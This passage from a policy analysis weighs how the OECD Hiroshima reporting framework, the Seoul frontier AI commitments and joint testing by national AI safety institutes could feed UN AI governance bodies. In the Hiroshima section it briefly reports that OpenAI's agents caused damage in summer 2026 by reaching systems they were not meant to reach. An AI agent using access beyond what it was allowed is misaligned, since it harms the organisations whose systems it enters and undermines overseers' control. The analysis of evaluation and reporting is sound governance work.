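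On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 at a technology industry event beside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. To get more small and medium-sized firms to take part, the OECD (2026) simplified the form and let organisations focus on the questions that fit their role, whether they build models, build applications or only use them. It also updated the form for AI agents. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then look up what each one does.

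At the launch, the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had promised to complete the new form. Its list names 55 organisations, probably the companies France meant when it told the Dialogue that 56 had signed up to the Hiroshima principles. If so, they promised more than France implied, because each agreed to file a report. Organisations filed 31 reports between June and September 2026, compared with 25 in 2025, so at least 24 of the 55 had still not reported.

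The list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, but also the Paris transport operator RATP, the online retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic reported in 2025 but are not on it, though they can still report again. The broader membership helps Japan argue that Hiroshima is not just a code for a few very large companies. The list is less useful to a ministry that wants to know how frontier developers test their models, since most organisations on it do not build such models.

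Answering a questionnaire for the consultations before Geneva, the OECD named two existing initiatives that the Dialogue should build on: the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 46 countries and the EU that works within the OECD, and the Hiroshima framework. It reported that companies had found reporting under the framework useful for coordinating their own teams, comparing themselves with international standards, and dealing with clients and investors. These are all benefits to the companies, and the OECD's submission contains nothing on whether reporting led any of them to change or delay a model. The submission also attributes the 25 reports of 2025 to nine organisations, which must be a slip, since CAIDP lists 17 that published reports in April of that year alone.

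The OECD wanted the Dialogue to connect existing efforts, avoid duplicating them and bring them to a wider audience. Resolution 79/325 allows all of this under its clauses on best practices and on interoperability. The OECD did not ask governments to endorse the framework. The OECD (2026) posted the text on 29 June with a note that it does not necessarily reflect the official views of the organisation or its member countries, so strictly speaking no government had made the offer.

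The interoperability clause suits the framework well, because there is already some evidence of how closely the framework matches other rules. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the questions in version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and the EU code of practice for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions touched on something the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, were strongly or partly aligned. The figures give some support to Infosys's warning in Geneva that frameworks match much better in their headings than in their details, but a company that has done the EU paperwork would still have a good start on its Hiroshima report.

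The Panel could also take up the framework as existing research. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the first round, covering 20 organisations, and was available to the Panel's members when they wrote their preliminary report, which does not mention the framework. The newer reports bear directly on the Panel's first brief. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the agents' risks. Only eight of the 26 assess an agent together with the tools, data and systems it can reach, and not just the model inside it. The Panel could usefully report that figure to governments, because OpenAI's agents did their damage in the summer of 2026 by reaching systems they were not supposed to reach. It would have to add that companies which volunteer for such an exercise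 are probably more careful than the rest.

Timing is the main difficulty. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in a longer analysis, which may not appear before the Panel's next report is due in May. The Panel's members could count the published answers themselves, because this would be analysis of existing material.

The framework is unlikely to get into agreed text, at least under its own name, and its sponsors have lately done little to help. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in 2023 and referred to it at their next two summits, in Italy and Canada, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to it in the texts the leaders adopted at Évian in June 2026. The leaders had nine declarations to adopt, so the agenda may just have been crowded. But a Japanese diplomat who proposes the process by name at the UN must now expect to be asked why the G7's own leaders left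 it out.

Support outside the G7 has been growing. Brookings once counted 57 countries and one region in the Friends Group that endorses the process, and by March 2026 the group had 66 members, about a third as many as the UN. Two UN bodies, the UN Development Programme and the United Nations University, belong to a companion group for organisations. China and Pakistan could still object to a reference to a G7 code on the grounds they gave or implied in 2026.

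Eligibility is a practical obstacle too. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, only organisations based in jurisdictions that met certain conditions could take part. If the full version keeps that rule, governments at the UN would be recommending a form that some of their own companies could not file.

The most likely wording would therefore encourage developers to report publicly on how they manage risks, "drawing on existing reporting frameworks", and would not mention the G7 or the OECD. Companies could then cite their Hiroshima reports as their response to the UN text. The OECD would gain users even though the text did not credit it.

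### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are harder to bring into a UN text because companies, not governments, made them. Paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325 provides only for an understanding among governments. If governments endorsed the Seoul text word for word, they would be approving the companies' promises without committing to anything themselves.

Each company also sets its own thresholds. Suppose one developer decides to stop when a model could help a biology student make a known pathogen, and another only when a model could help a trained expert make a new one. Both have kept the Seoul promise, but the second may release a model that the first would have held back. Governments that welcomed "risk thresholds" in general would be welcoming both thresholds, and if they wanted a single one, they would have to choose it without a recommendation from the Panel.

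So far the commitments have got furthest as evidence, though neither body has cited them by name. The Panel cited three companies' frameworks but not the commitments behind them, and the nearest reference in Geneva was Rebecca Finlay's general remark about the summit pledges. Nothing in the mandate explains this omission. Under the clause on best practices, any of the companies could describe a case in New York in May 2027 in which it delayed a model because of its framework. Any delegate could also ask a company why it had no such case to describe, but the Dialogue cannot make the company attend or answer.

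To get into the common understandings, the commitments would have to become something that governments do. The obvious candidates are the governments of the six countries where the first 16 companies are headquartered. They could agree to encourage their own developers to publish thresholds, to check whether the developers respect them, and to warn other governments when a model already in use abroad has crossed one. A state like Bangladesh would benefit much more from that than from a sentence welcoming voluntary commitments.

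There is a partial precedent. The day after the companies made their promises in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in a statement that they would work with companies to identify thresholds for severe risk, and that they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris summit produced no common thresholds. If 27 fairly like-minded governments could not agree on thresholds in nine months, 193 are unlikely to do so by September 2027, although they could agree to start work on them.

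The United States would have to accept any text of this kind because most of the companies are based there, and its policy in 2026 is mixed. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June that sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. The government therefore wants early access to dangerous models and is willing to ask companies for it, but it prefers to ask them itself, and the arrangement does not require it to share what it learns.

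The Seoul text may offer a way round this, because in it the companies agreed that their thresholds should be in line with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. If governments agreed in 2027 on even one intolerable outcome, such as an AI model that helps private groups to make biological weapons, a diplomat could ask each company whether its threshold reflects that. A company could reasonably reply that a set of non-binding understandings is not the kind of agreement it had in mind, but it would have to say so in public.

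Information about whether companies keep their promises will remain scarce in any case. At the July forum that Tanner and colleagues recorded, participants complained that outsiders see little of how frontier developers manage risks beyond published frameworks and model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. They suggested separating information that should be public from information that only institutions and evaluators should see. Both UN bodies would get only the public information, since neither could keep a company's secrets while serving 193 governments.

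The Hiroshima framework could supply some of the missing information, because a company could naturally explain its thresholds when answering the questions on identifying and managing risk. Only five of the first 16 Seoul companies are on the OECD's list of pledges for version 2.0: Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Governments that care about the Seoul commitments could ask the other eleven to fill in the existing form before seeking new text at the UN.

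### Joint testing by the safety institutes

The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still had its ten founding members in July 2026: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. The UK government coordinates the network. Members have agreed to cooperate on ways of testing advanced AI, but its rules don't require them to test a particular model, publish a result or act on it. Kenya and Singapore belong to the G77, which gives the network a slightly better claim than the G7 to represent more than the rich countries.

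The network has run three joint exercises, each a little more ambitious than the last. In the November 2024 pilot, members ran the same model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. They also recorded settings such as maximum answer length, because small differences in these can change a score, as Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This is probably the exercise that Qinghua Lu described in Geneva.

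The third exercise, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not name the United States among the participants in that exercise, and the Australian list for the language exercise does not include it either. The United States remains a member of the network, but it seems to have had little part in the recent joint tests, even though its government has the best access to frontier models.

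In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for independent evaluators outside government. It covers how to choose a test that fits the question, how to make results comparable, what records to keep, and how to get a model to show the most it can do. The last of these matters because a badly written prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless.

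Individual institutes published shorter pieces alongside it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI product, including its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first ask which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. A regulator with three technical staff would probably find the French advice more useful than most of what governments said in Geneva.

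All of this can enter the Panel's work as research. In this respect the institutes' output fits resolution 79/325 better than the Hiroshima reports or the Seoul promises do, because it consists of methods and findings. The Panel's members can cite the guidance, compare it with other published methods and informally consult the people who wrote it. They have not yet done so, but the guidance came too late for the preliminary report and is in time for the next one.

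The British minister and Lu have already presented the network's work at the Dialogue, under the clause on best practices. The institutes could also train testers from other countries under the capacity-building clause. They would give up little by doing so, since a method is no less useful when more people know it. Governments could agree in the common understandings that tests of AI models should be comparable across countries and languages. Pakistan, which asked in Geneva for help to check models for itself, would have little reason to object as long as the text did not make the network the authority on how to test.

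However, a method is of limited use without a model to try it on, and the Panel and the Dialogue have no access to unreleased models that they could share. Developers give that access under agreements with particular governments. The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Belonging to the same network as Kenya does not allow the center to pass its access on to Kenya.

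A ministry in Dhaka could use the published methods to run the same test as the British institute if the developer has released the model for anyone to download and the ministry has enough computing power. If the model is available only as a commercial service, the ministry could test the version that ordinary customers use. It could not test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off, and those tests best show what a model could do if misused.

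Even the methods are not wholly public. In its contribution to the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattack datasets, and effective ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help an attacker, and a developer that trained a model on the questions would spoil the test. The secrecy is justified, but it means outsiders would get the procedure and have to write the most sensitive questions themselves.

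The network also has competition. At a July 2026 summit in Geneva organised by ITU, a UN agency open to every UN member, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool testing capacity and benchmarks around the world. ITU also has a standards group working on benchmarks, so testing methods might reach most governments as ITU standards before the Panel or the Dialogue takes them up. If China backs the ITU route and Western countries back the network, governments will have difficulty agreeing on any sentence in the common understandings that names either one.

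### A proposal to combine them

In their January 2026 guidance for the Dialogue, Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework as the first annex to their roadmap. It would contain a common method for testing frontier models, shared categories of risk, minimum transparency requirements, and thresholds for disclosure, presumably the points at which a developer would have to report its findings. Anyone drafting it would need something from each of the three outputs: the institutes' methods, the Seoul idea of thresholds set in advance, and the Hiroshima questions about what companies disclose. Camelli and de Mooij themselves cite the Hiroshima process as an initiative to build on.

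They acknowledge that the framework needs the developers' cooperation, because only the developers can give access to their models and safety data. This is the hardest condition to meet. Companies have some reason to help, since one accepted test would be cheaper than a different one in every market, and the OECD's submission makes a similar point about the cost of inconsistent rules. But the companies have so far chosen which governments get access, and a common UN method would not give them a reason to extend it to more.

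The framework also depends on the Panel. In their proposal, published a few weeks before the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Camelli and de Mooij want the Panel to develop the method with national regulators, and describe it as a body that "defines evaluation protocols, and recommends benchmarks for responsible model development". The resolution does not support that description. The Panel could report that one published test gives more consistent results than another, but telling developers which test to use would go well beyond its mandate.

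The paper's 24-month schedule is also a problem. It sets aside six months for consultations, a year for round tables that draw on the Panel's work, and six months for negotiating a text to send to the General Assembly. If the 24 months began when the Assembly's President appointed the first Co-Chairs, on 31 October 2025, they would end about a month after the high-level review is due. Governments were also meant to settle the list of annexes early on, but the four areas of convergence from Geneva do not include one. Money would be short as well, since the UN provided no new regular funds for the Dialogue and the paper expects it to rely on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff.

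Camelli and de Mooij also foresee resistance from the sponsors of the Hiroshima process and the summits, who may see a UN framework as a rival. They compare this with international tax, where governments have been negotiating a UN convention while the OECD and the G20 run their own process. They suggest presenting the UN's role as complementary, as López and the OECD have done. That may reassure the G7, but it would not satisfy a government like Pakistan's, which wants safety norms to come from the UN.

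A smaller version would fit the mandates. The Panel could write a brief comparing published methods for testing frontier models. Governments could agree in 2027 that comparable tests are a priority, and the Assembly could use its review to assign someone to maintain a common method, much as it used the Compact to order the creation of the two bodies. Most countries would then know how to test a model properly, but they could still do so only after its release.

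The table sets the three outputs against the four degrees of uptake as they stood in early December 2026.

| Degree of uptake | Hiroshima reporting framework | Seoul commitments | Joint testing by the institutes | What the mandate permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel cites it as evidence | Not yet | In part: three company frameworks cited, the promise itself not mentioned | Not yet: network listed as a forum, no test results used | Citing and comparing any published report, framework or method | New tests by the Panel; policy recommendations; any right to unpublished results |
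| Participants discuss it at the Dialogue | Yes: Japan, France, Australia and others, plus the OECD's submission | Barely: one reference to the summits' pledges | Yes: the British minister and a Panel member | Any participant may raise it | Military uses of AI |
| A Co-Chairs' summary records it | Not named in the areas of convergence | Not named in the areas of convergence | Not named in the areas of convergence | Naming any of the three without governments' permission | Treating the summary as a text that governments have agreed |
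| Governments agree text based on it | No; a general line on public reporting is possible | No; would need rewriting as a task for home governments | No; a line on comparable tests is possible | Endorsing it by name or repeating its substance in the common understandings | Companies signing the text; legal duties; access to models |
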